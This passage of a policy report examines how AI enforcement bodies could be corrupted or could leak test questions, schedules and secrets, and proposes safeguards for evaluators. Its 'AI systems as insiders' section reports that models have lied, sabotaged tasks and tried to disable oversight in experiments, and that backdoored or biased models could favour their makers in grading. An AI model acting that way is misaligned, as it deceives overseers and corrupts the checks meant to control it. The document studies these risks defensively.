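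Hadfield and Clark propose to address both problems by having the government oversee the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that produced bad results. This could work well for frequent harms, such as chatbots giving wrong medical advice, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon have visibly worse records. But it would work badly for rare disasters. Suppose lenient regulation doubles the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. A strict regulator would then have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a lenient regulator an 82% chance. A government that judged them only by results would probably see no difference between them before a catastrophe happened.

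It would have to retest some of the models itself, which would require the same scarce evaluators that private regulators and developers were competing to hire. The draft US bill on licensed auditors would not force developers to carry out the auditors' recommendations. Developers would therefore have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, since a harsh report would do them less harm, but they would also have less reason to fix the problems a good auditor found.

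## What AI enforcement bodies could leak, and what should stay secret

Even an evaluator who would never change a verdict has information that other people would pay for. Some of this information, such as test questions, belongs to the enforcement body. The body may be less careful with information that belongs to others, such as a developer's model weights, because it would bear little of the loss from a leak.

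As in the earlier comparison of leaks, the replacement times below are rough judgments.

| What the body holds | Who would want it | What a leak would cost | Time to replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpublished test questions | The developer under test | Scores no longer show what the model can do | Weeks or months of expert work |
| Unpublished pass thresholds | The developer under test | The developer can aim for just inside the line | Days, if the rules allow a change |
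| Inspection schedules | Data-centre owners and chip buyers | The visits on the schedule find nothing | Hours |
| Methods for finding undeclared data centres | Governments with something to hide | Sites the method would have found | Years, if another method exists |
| Whistleblowers' identities | Their employers or governments | The person's career or safety, and future reports | Never, for that person |
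| Model weights and designs | Rival developers and foreign intelligence services | The developer's lead over its rivals | Never, though newer models make them less valuable |
| Security flaws found in testing | Criminals and hostile states | The safety of everyone who uses the model | However long a repair takes |

Losing one method of finding data centres matters less if the enforcement body has several. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect secret data centres or forbidden training runs. Five need no permission from the suspected country: satellite images, whistleblowers, electricity use, customs records and financial records.

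Suppose three independent methods have a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of finding a hidden site. Together they have a 79% chance. If a leak lets the site's owner defeat the best method, the other two still have a 58% chance. But an employee who knows how the enforcement body uses all three could leak all of them, so dividing that knowledge among several people would be safer.

### Leaked test questions and inflated scores

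AI researchers know a good deal about what happens when a model has seen the test questions, because developers often train models on them by accident. The huge collections of text they use may include published tests and their answers.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled comparison of two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Researchers trained one copy on 15,000 ordinary examples and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus six complete tests, repeated three times. The copy that had seen the tests averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% for the other. It scored 40% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 21.7%, but the two copies did equally well on another competition.

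A copy trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples averaged 61.2%. So a developer can raise a score by training on the test or on more good data, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The amount of leakage varies widely between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) prompted four public base models (models that developers have not yet tuned for conversation) with a few questions from a test and let them continue writing. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

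The researchers propose recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 40 of those 90 had leaked, its adjusted score is 50. This is probably too harsh, because the model might have answered some of the 40 correctly without the leak. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) finds that two models with nearly the same score can deserve quite different levels of confidence.

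An insider might be able to make a test useless by leaking only a few of its questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once many questions are too easy or too well known, most of the useful information comes from the few that remain hard and unexposed. If only 20 of 500 questions distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, leaking those 20 could ruin the test.

These four studies concern public tests on which developers want high scores. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer wants a low score, so it would have to train the model to fail the leaked questions. None of the studies measured how well that works. They apply more directly to tests of safeguards, in which the developer wants the model to refuse as many harmful requests as possible. A model trained to refuse the leaked requests might still comply with slightly different ones.

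An enforcement body could check whether its test questions have leaked by keeping a reserve set that most of its staff never see. If the two sets were equally difficult and a model refused 98% of the harmful requests in the main set but only 70% in the reserve set, the body would have good reason to suspect a leak.

### Chip buyers and staged inspections

The best-documented attempt to deceive a government inspection of AI hardware involves servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, a manager named Steven Chang and a contractor named Willy Sun with conspiring to send servers containing restricted chips to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology To*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth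 of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use.

Prosecutors allege that the group put thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to fool the manufacturer's auditors, who visited in August 2025. The auditors counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December the group allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. The day before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

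Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove the allegations against Liaw and Chang.

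Some of those allegations concern the manufacturer's auditors. Prosecutors say that Chang helped control what auditors could see and arranged for a "friendly" one, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that one auditor was allegedly enjoying himself at the buyer's expense when he should have been at the site. If so, the buyer avoided a proper inspection by paying for some entertainment. Prosecutors say that the group had diverted $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks that spring.

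The group evidently knew at least a day ahead that the government inspector was coming. None of the three defendants is a government official, and the buyer may simply have learned the date while arranging the visit. A surprise visit would have left less time to prepare the replicas. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the replicas even if the group had known the date for weeks.

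In a second case, a supplier may have interfered with an investigation. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Southeast Asia that it suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Unnamed officials told The New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from a senior Commerce official, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* that the inquiry then stalled. It later moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and nobody has proved improper interference.

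Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections of its equipment, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). That would have been two months before the alleged contact. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what the Commerce Department told Nvidia about Megaspeed. A government may have good reason to warn a supplier about a suspicious customer, since the supplier can stop shipments at once. But the more people who know about an investigation, the more likely the customer is to hear of it.

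On 8 December 2026, prosecutors charged another man, Sam Shao, in the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. The allegation supports the original suspicion about the company, but it isn't evidence that anyone improperly slowed the Commerce Department's inquiry.

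### Inspectors for an international AI agreement

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would have to decide whose inspectors to trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules about the computations in data centres within a few years. One of its schemes would put special verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse confidential information without revealing it to either.

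This would give human inspectors less to leak. But people would still have to make, install and check the hardware, so a foreign government might try to bribe a technician instead of an inspector.

Verification can also create new secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that checking every chip at its declared location would help inspectors, but armed forces would not want a rival to know where all their chips were. A leaked list of locations could help someone plan a cyberattack. They suggest that special hardware could let inspectors monitor the chips without learning exactly where they are.

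Past arms-control agreements show whom governments have been willing to accept as inspectors. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. (Another team using the same database counts 33 agreements.) In bilateral agreements, the two parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In agreements with more than two parties, the parties inspected each other under 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspected them under 26%, and an existing outside body did under 21%.

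These figures show what negotiators agreed to, but they don't show which inspectors leaked least. One treaty can also contain several mechanisms, so the 58 mechanisms don't represent 58 separate decisions.

When countries inspect each other, each inspector's loyalty is clear. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspected country would probably find these inspectors hard to bribe, because their own government vets them and can prosecute them for spying. But it has to assume that everything they see will reach a rival's intelligence service. This could be a bigger obstacle in AI than with missiles, since a rival might be able to copy a training method from a brief description.

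A treaty body's findings are harder to dismiss as political, but its staff have more divided loyalties. They may come from rival countries and expect to return home, as most staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at that agency and at the chemical weapons inspectorate earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while some senior AI engineers earn $500,000 to $3 million.

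The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits employment to seven years, which reportedly drives away expertise. The limit also creates a steady supply of former inspectors. A body with 100 inspectors and the same limit would lose at least 14 a year on average, so after 14 years about 200 former inspectors would know something about its methods.

Giving AI inspections to an existing inspection body would avoid the need for new vetting and security systems. However, one corrupt employee might then be able to leak secrets from both the AI inspections and the body's other inspections, and the body would still have to recruit AI experts.

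Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspectors were responsible for nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, which a country can demand when it suspects another of cheating. They take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties distrust each other. The pattern may also arise because agreements with many members were more likely to include both challenge inspections and an institution to carry them out. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government inspections of AI laboratories under bilateral agreements, while laying the groundwork for an international body.

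Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international body that would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with site visits when something looked wrong. Fewer inspectors would see inside each data centre, but the information would flow into one system, whose administrators could leak far more than any single inspector.

### AI systems as insiders

An enforcement body might use AI to write test questions, grade a model's answers or summarise whistleblowers' reports. This would fit a wider trend. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of American federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week.

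An enforcement body that uses a model running on a developer's computers sends its secrets to a company it may be inspecting. A contract could forbid the developer from looking at them, but the body would struggle to check whether the developer had complied. The body could avoid sending them by running the model on its own computers.

It wouldn't reveal whether the model had a hidden bias. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could tamper with a model's training so that it served the attacker's interests, either always or only when it encountered a particular trigger. They thought models were not yet capable of secretly pursuing someone's interests across many different situations, but might be soon. A much cruder bias would be enough to corrupt an inspection, such as the model grading its maker's products generously. This could happen without anyone planning it if the model rated answers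 in its own style more highly.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that agencies should treat AI models as potential insider threats. Like an employee, a model may have permission to read secret files, and it could leak or damage them by mistake or in pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Most American insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so agencies' security programmes may not cover AI. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that agencies try to provoke misbehaviour in a model before using it, then monitor it continuously.

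They cite experiments in which models lied, sabotaged tasks or tried to disable oversight, but acknowledge that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. They also go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, because an agency can test a model in ways that would never work on an employee.

For example, the agency could ask a model to judge the same inspection file 1,000 times under its maker's name and 1,000 times under a rival's. If the model cleared the file 40% of the time under its maker's name and 30% under the rival's, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The agency couldn't repeat the test this way on a human evaluator, who would remember the file. The test would miss a bias triggered by something the agency hadn't thought to include.

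Using several copies of one model would add little protection, because whatever fooled or corrupted one copy would probably fool or corrupt the others. An enforcement body could instead use models from different developers and keep each model off cases involving its own developer.

### How much to publish

For security reasons, the White House ordered CAISI (now CAISSI) to stop publishing its assessments, and some of the arguments for secrecy are good. A detailed account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would help criminals defeat them too. Even without those details, criminals can learn from a report which model to try. Published scores can also reveal information about the test. If a developer submits 20 versions of a model and sees an exact score for each, it can learn which changes raise the score without seeing the questions.

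But classification also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a weak or biased assessment. Under the earlier bribery formula, an inspector with $200,000 to lose would accept any bribe above about $10,500 if the chance of discovery were 5%. If outside scrutiny raised that chance to 30%, the bribe would have to exceed about $86,000. These probabilities are invented, but the minimum bribe clearly rises with the chance of discovery. Secrecy also does little to stop leaks by people with authorized access, like the CIA employee who sold the satellite manual.

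The Office of Senator Budd (2026) argues in its letter that publishing findings also helps other researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe models. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", while supporting the National Security Agency's work on the most serious security risks.

An enforcement body could publish its findings but withhold its test questions and inspection schedules. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification. Publishing the findings would make it harder for an official to bury or rewrite them, because the evaluators who did the work could see that the public version was wrong.

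To expose half-hearted tests, the body should also publish how many attempts the testers made, how long they spent, what tools they used and how much access they had to the model. It can do this without revealing any test questions.

Outsiders would also need some assurance that the hidden questions were fair. Before a test, the body could publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. When the body retired the questions, perhaps a year later, it could release them so that anyone could check them against the fingerprint and judge whether they had been too easy. Some questions about biological weapons would never be safe to release, but a trusted foreign institute could review those.

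Inspection dates need less protection once a visit is over, but it would be safer to publish them after the year ends, so that companies can't work out how many visits remain.

Pass thresholds should probably be public from the start. A developer could then aim to barely pass, but outsiders could tell if the enforcement body changed a threshold to help someone. In Gujarat, one sign that auditors were lying was that so many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Nobody could have noticed this if the limit had been secret.

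Security flaws are the hardest case. A body can usually announce that it has found a serious flaw and publish the details after the developer has fixed it. But if anyone can download the model's weights, no fix will reach every copy, and the details may have to stay secret indefinitely. An official could abuse this exception to protect a developer by calling an embarrassing finding a security risk. That would be harder if people outside the body's chain of command had to approve each exception and review it every few months.

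## Rules that protect inspectors' independence and secrets

Evaluators who work for the US government are already subject to the ethics laws for federal officials. Congress wrote those laws mainly with contracts, permits and lobbying in mind. They are strict about bribes but have gaps in how they cover leaks and the jobs officials take after leaving government.

### What American law already forbids

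Section 201 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to give or take anything of value in exchange for influence over an official act, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Rewarding an official for an act without a prior deal carries up to two years.

The section also covers people who act on the government's behalf without being its employees. In *Dixson v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the section to two managers of a private non-profit that distributed federal grants. Staff of a private auditor that judges AI models under a government licence might count as public officials for the same reason, or a court might decide that they are more like ordinary accountants. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to an AI bill.

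Paying an official in advance to leak test questions is a crime under section 201, because the section also forbids paying an official to breach an official duty. A gift given afterwards is harder to prosecute. The lesser offence that covers such gifts requires an official act, and in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) the Supreme Court limited that term to formal exercises of government power, which probably excludes emailing test questions to a friend.

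Under another law, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, federal employees can face up to a year in prison for disclosing trade secrets they learn at work. It protects the developer's secrets much better than the enforcement body's own test plans. Since the KPMG convictions were thrown out, prosecutors can't count on the wire fraud law to punish leaks of those plans.

Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law under which David Sacks received waivers, also covers the finances of an official's spouse, minor children, and any company with which the official is negotiating a job. It exempts small holdings of listed shares, so an evaluator could test Google's models while owning $15,000 of its parent company's stock. A larger gap is that the ban on helping a future employer applies only once job talks begin, so an evaluator who hopes for an offer from a developer can go on testing its models.

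Under Section 207, former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally. For two years after leaving, they also may not do so on matters that were under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials may not lobby their former agency about anything for a year. These rules don't prevent former officials from working for a company they oversaw. An evaluator could test a company's model in March, join the company in June, and advise its staff on how government testers think, as long as they kept confidential details secret and left contact with the government to others.

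### Stricter rules for banks and nuclear plants

Under a 2004 law, anyone who serves as a bank's senior examiner for at least two months of their last year in government may not accept pay from that bank, or the company that owns it, for one year after leaving. Congress passed the law after the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for the bank. Offenders face a fine of up to $250,000 and a ban from the industry of up to five years.

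The law doesn't cover AI, and copying it word for word would not help much. An evaluator who led a six-week test at each of five developers could join any of them immediately, because each test would fall short of the law's two-month threshold. The specialist who wrote the test questions could also join immediately, because the rule applies only to the person in charge.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, at least two of whom work at each American nuclear power plant, are the closest existing model for embedded evaluators. The commission has long limited them to seven years at one plant, and it warns them in its guidance about socialising with plant staff. It also bans many of its employees, and their spouses and minor children, from owning shares in the nuclear companies on its list. Plants must give inspectors the same access as regular employees, and plant staff may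 not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

The share ban and the rule against warnings would work well for inspectors at AI companies, but the seven-year limit would be too long. An evaluator who arrived at a developer in late 2019, before ChatGPT existed, could still be there. The commission's rules also mostly cover inspectors while they are at the plant. If one later wants to work for the plant's owner, the main restriction is section 207, which has gaps.

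European Union officials are bound by a duty of secrecy for life, and they must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Former senior officials normally may not lobby their old colleagues for 12 months on matters they handled.

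These rules cover the AI Office's junior technical staff, whom the American one-year lobbying ban usually misses. The rules also depend heavily on how strict the Commission wants to be. It has 30 working days to object to a job, and if it doesn't object in that time, the official may take the job. Outside experts whom the Commission appoints are not its staff, and the checks on them mostly concern past contracts, so an expert could finish testing a model and start consulting for its developer soon afterwards.

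### What the American bills would add

Congress has several AI proposals before it, none of which is law, and they differ on who should test models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for evaluators inside AI developers.

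In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions. But his MONITOR Act, introduced in December, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organisations, the private auditors described earlier.

Which ethics laws apply depends largely on whether evaluators work for the government or for a private auditor. Sections 207 and 208 would cover government evaluators from their first day but would not cover a private auditor's employees, so a bill that relies on private auditors needs its own rules on shareholdings and later jobs.

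The bills address independence mostly by regulating the auditing organisation rather than the people in it. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would let CAISSI revoke an auditor's licence for "material failures of independence", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The FRONTIER Act adopted the core of that draft in July. It includes conflict-of-interest rules for auditors, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, adds that Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry. That report could reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as one developer hiring many former auditors.

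In both versions, however, the developer hires its own auditor. Anthropic's draft bill has the same weakness. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment is "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but factories in Gujarat got lenient audits without offering one, and a developer could still replace a harsh evaluator the following year.

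The problem is becoming urgent. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so developers may choose their auditors before any of these independence rules exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central organisation to accredit and fund evaluators, which could end the direct payments.

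Trahan's office defends private auditors in its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Institute for Security and Technology argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. The institute has the better argument on independence, because in a market with about five customers, each has a lot of power over the auditors. Whether government testing would be faster depends on whether the government can hire good testers.

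The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, compared with about $15 million now, and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The higher pay would also help by bringing some evaluators under the one-year lobbying ban, which started at about $195,000 of basic pay in 2025. Ordinary federal staff don't reach that threshold because local supplements don't count towards it.

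Money that Congress authorises can't be spent until Congress also appropriates it. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act appropriates nothing and puts the system under an official whom the commerce secretary appoints, without Senate approval or a fixed term. Transformer reports that a separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the centre a permanent basis in law but only $20 million, because a House rule blocked anything higher.

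The Great American AI Act would also let the centre collect fees from auditors and large developers. A fee fixed by law is safer than a contract because developers can't withhold it after a bad report. The centre would still have a few big payers, and they could lobby Congress to cut the fee.

Under the draft, state attorneys general could choose to receive every audit report, so a captured federal office couldn't bury a bad finding. But more offices would then hold developers' secrets. If 20 states signed up and each had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18%.

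Another provision would make auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Without immunity, most firms might refuse the work, because a single AI disaster could bankrupt them. But the threat of a lawsuit also makes auditors careful. Without that threat, a lenient auditor's main risk would be losing its licence.

The draft would protect whistleblowers at AI companies, who could get their jobs back with double back pay if their employer retaliated. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* found no such protection in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The draft still seems to leave out auditors' employees. Someone who reports that their boss softened a test for a client needs protection from the auditing firm, but the draft's official summary mentions only retaliation by AI companies. The Whistleblower Protection Act already gives federal evaluators some protection.

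The same summary doesn't mention divestment or later jobs for either the centre's staff or the auditors. It does cover outside fellows, contractors and consultants, who would have to certify that they won't perform "inherently governmental functions". A researcher on loan from a developer presumably couldn't sign the verdict, but might still help design a weak test.

The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's penalties, incident reporting and emergency powers, but doesn't mention the evaluators' pay, shares or later careers. The bill may contain rules on these that the press release leaves out. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text in November, so they could also add such rules before introducing it.

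### A design for embedded evaluators

A government could organise evaluators inside companies by placing six in each of five AI developers, or 30 in all, while a small team at headquarters writes secret tests. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Part of the design | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two evaluators must sign every clearance | Bribery of one person | Up to twice the staff time |
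| Fixed terms: 18 months for team leaders, three years for specialists | Growing loyalty to the company | Time lost learning new systems |
| A lottery decides each leader's next company | Favours in return for later favours | Leaders learn several rivals' secrets |
| A central fund pays all salaries and expenses | Dependence on the company | A compulsory levy or more public money |
| Only two people know the dates of surprise tests | Leaked schedules | Clashes and wasted visits |
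| Logs record who opened which file | Leaks that nobody can trace | Many false alarms |
| A separate office investigates staff, including the director | Corrupt or captured managers | More people with access to secrets |

At the 0.7 reporting rate used earlier, an evaluator working alone would fail to report a bribe offer 30% of the time. Pairing evaluators who decide independently cuts the chance that neither reports it to 9%. Friends are less likely to report each other, so the body should change the pairs every few months. It could also pair a former employee of a developer with someone from outside the industry, since they would probably miss different things.

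If a newcomer needs four months to learn a company's systems, learning takes up 22% of an 18-month posting but 11% of a three-year one. The design therefore moves only the team leaders quickly, because they sign the reports and a company has most to gain from cultivating them. When a leader finishes at one company, each of the other four is equally likely to be their next posting, so the old company can't count on seeing them again soon and the new one can't court them in advance. After two or three companies, a leader should probably move to headquarters, because each posting adds to what they could leak.

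At $400,000 per evaluator for pay and expenses, the fund would need $12 million a year. That is 80% of the American centre's current budget but only 12% of what the Great American AI Act would authorise. If developers paid a levy into the fund, the law should set the amount so that they couldn't negotiate it. Evaluators should also pay for their own lunches rather than accept them from developers.

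Keeping test dates from the embedded teams will annoy them, and headquarters staff will sometimes arrive on a day when the model is offline. But it makes a leak much less likely. If all 30 evaluators knew the dates and each had a 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be about 45%, compared with 4% if only two people knew.

Logs would have helped in the KPMG case, in which Jeffrey Wada was able to open another team's inspection schedule, but somebody has to read them. If evaluators open 3,000 files a month and software flags 1% as unusual, investigators will get 360 alerts a year, nearly all innocent. Checking them at two hours each would take 720 hours, or somewhat less than half of one person's working year. The body could also give each evaluator a slightly different copy of sensitive documents, so that investigators could trace a leaked copy to its source.

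The investigations office must not report to the director, because the director may be corrupt. In the athletics case, both the federation's president and its head of anti-doping were. American agencies have inspectors general to do this work, but the US president can remove them, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025. Such an office therefore protects better against a bribed director than against political pressure.

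These safeguards slow testing, which could itself help a developer. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed testing framework under which a developer may release its model if the government misses a deadline. Under such a rule, a corrupt evaluator could help the developer without falsifying anything, by repeatedly asking for another week of checks until the deadline passed. Any deadline should leave time for the second signature, and a missed one should lead to an extension or a public explanation.

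The design also does little about half-hearted testing by a pair who are both tired or both too trusting. Only the surprise tests from headquarters would catch that.

### Strict job bans and scarce experts

The design so far has no rule on the jobs inspectors take after they leave, and this is where independence and expertise conflict most. Suppose a specialist plans to spend two years in government on $200,000 a year and then earn $450,000 a year at a developer. A one-year ban that forced them to spend a year at a university on $200,000 instead would cost them $250,000. Many would decline the government job. A ban that applied to everyone who might ever join a developer could leave an AI enforcement body with honest staff who lack the expertise to find dangerous capabilities.

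The enforcement body could compensate the people affected. If ten of the 30 evaluators left each year and each received the missing $250,000, the body would pay $2.5 million a year. The European Central Bank already pays an allowance to some former staff whom its cooling-off rules keep out of work. An AI body could hold the money back until the ban ended and cancel it if investigators found a leak or a bribe. Evaluators would then have more to lose from dishonesty, as the honest-wage condition requires.

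Some researchers would refuse to spend a year away from the newest models however much they were paid, because a year is a long time in this field. Teaching or doing research at a university or a non-profit would keep their skills fresher than not working.

A narrower ban would also discourage fewer people. The bank examiner rule is a good starting point if legislators extend it to specialists and replace the two-month minimum with a test of whether the person worked on the company's models at all. An evaluator who had worked on models from two of the five developers could still join any of the other three immediately. The ban would remove the reward for going easy on the first two, but it would not stop a rival from hiring the evaluator for their knowledge of those companies. Secrecy rules would have to cover that risk, and they are hard to enforce once the evaluator works for the rival.

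Higher pay during government service would make any ban easier to accept, and the body would have fewer leavers to worry about.

Enforcement bodies could instead train people who have never worked for a developer, such as security testers, biologists and nuclear inspectors. They would have fewer friends in the industry, but they might have other loyalties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. A body that rejected everyone with links to developers or to that movement would have very few experienced testers to choose from.

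Training is also slow. If it takes two years to turn a good security tester into a good model evaluator, a body that starts now will have its first graduates at the end of 2028 and will have to rely partly on former developer staff until then. Once the graduates were skilled, developers would try to hire them too.
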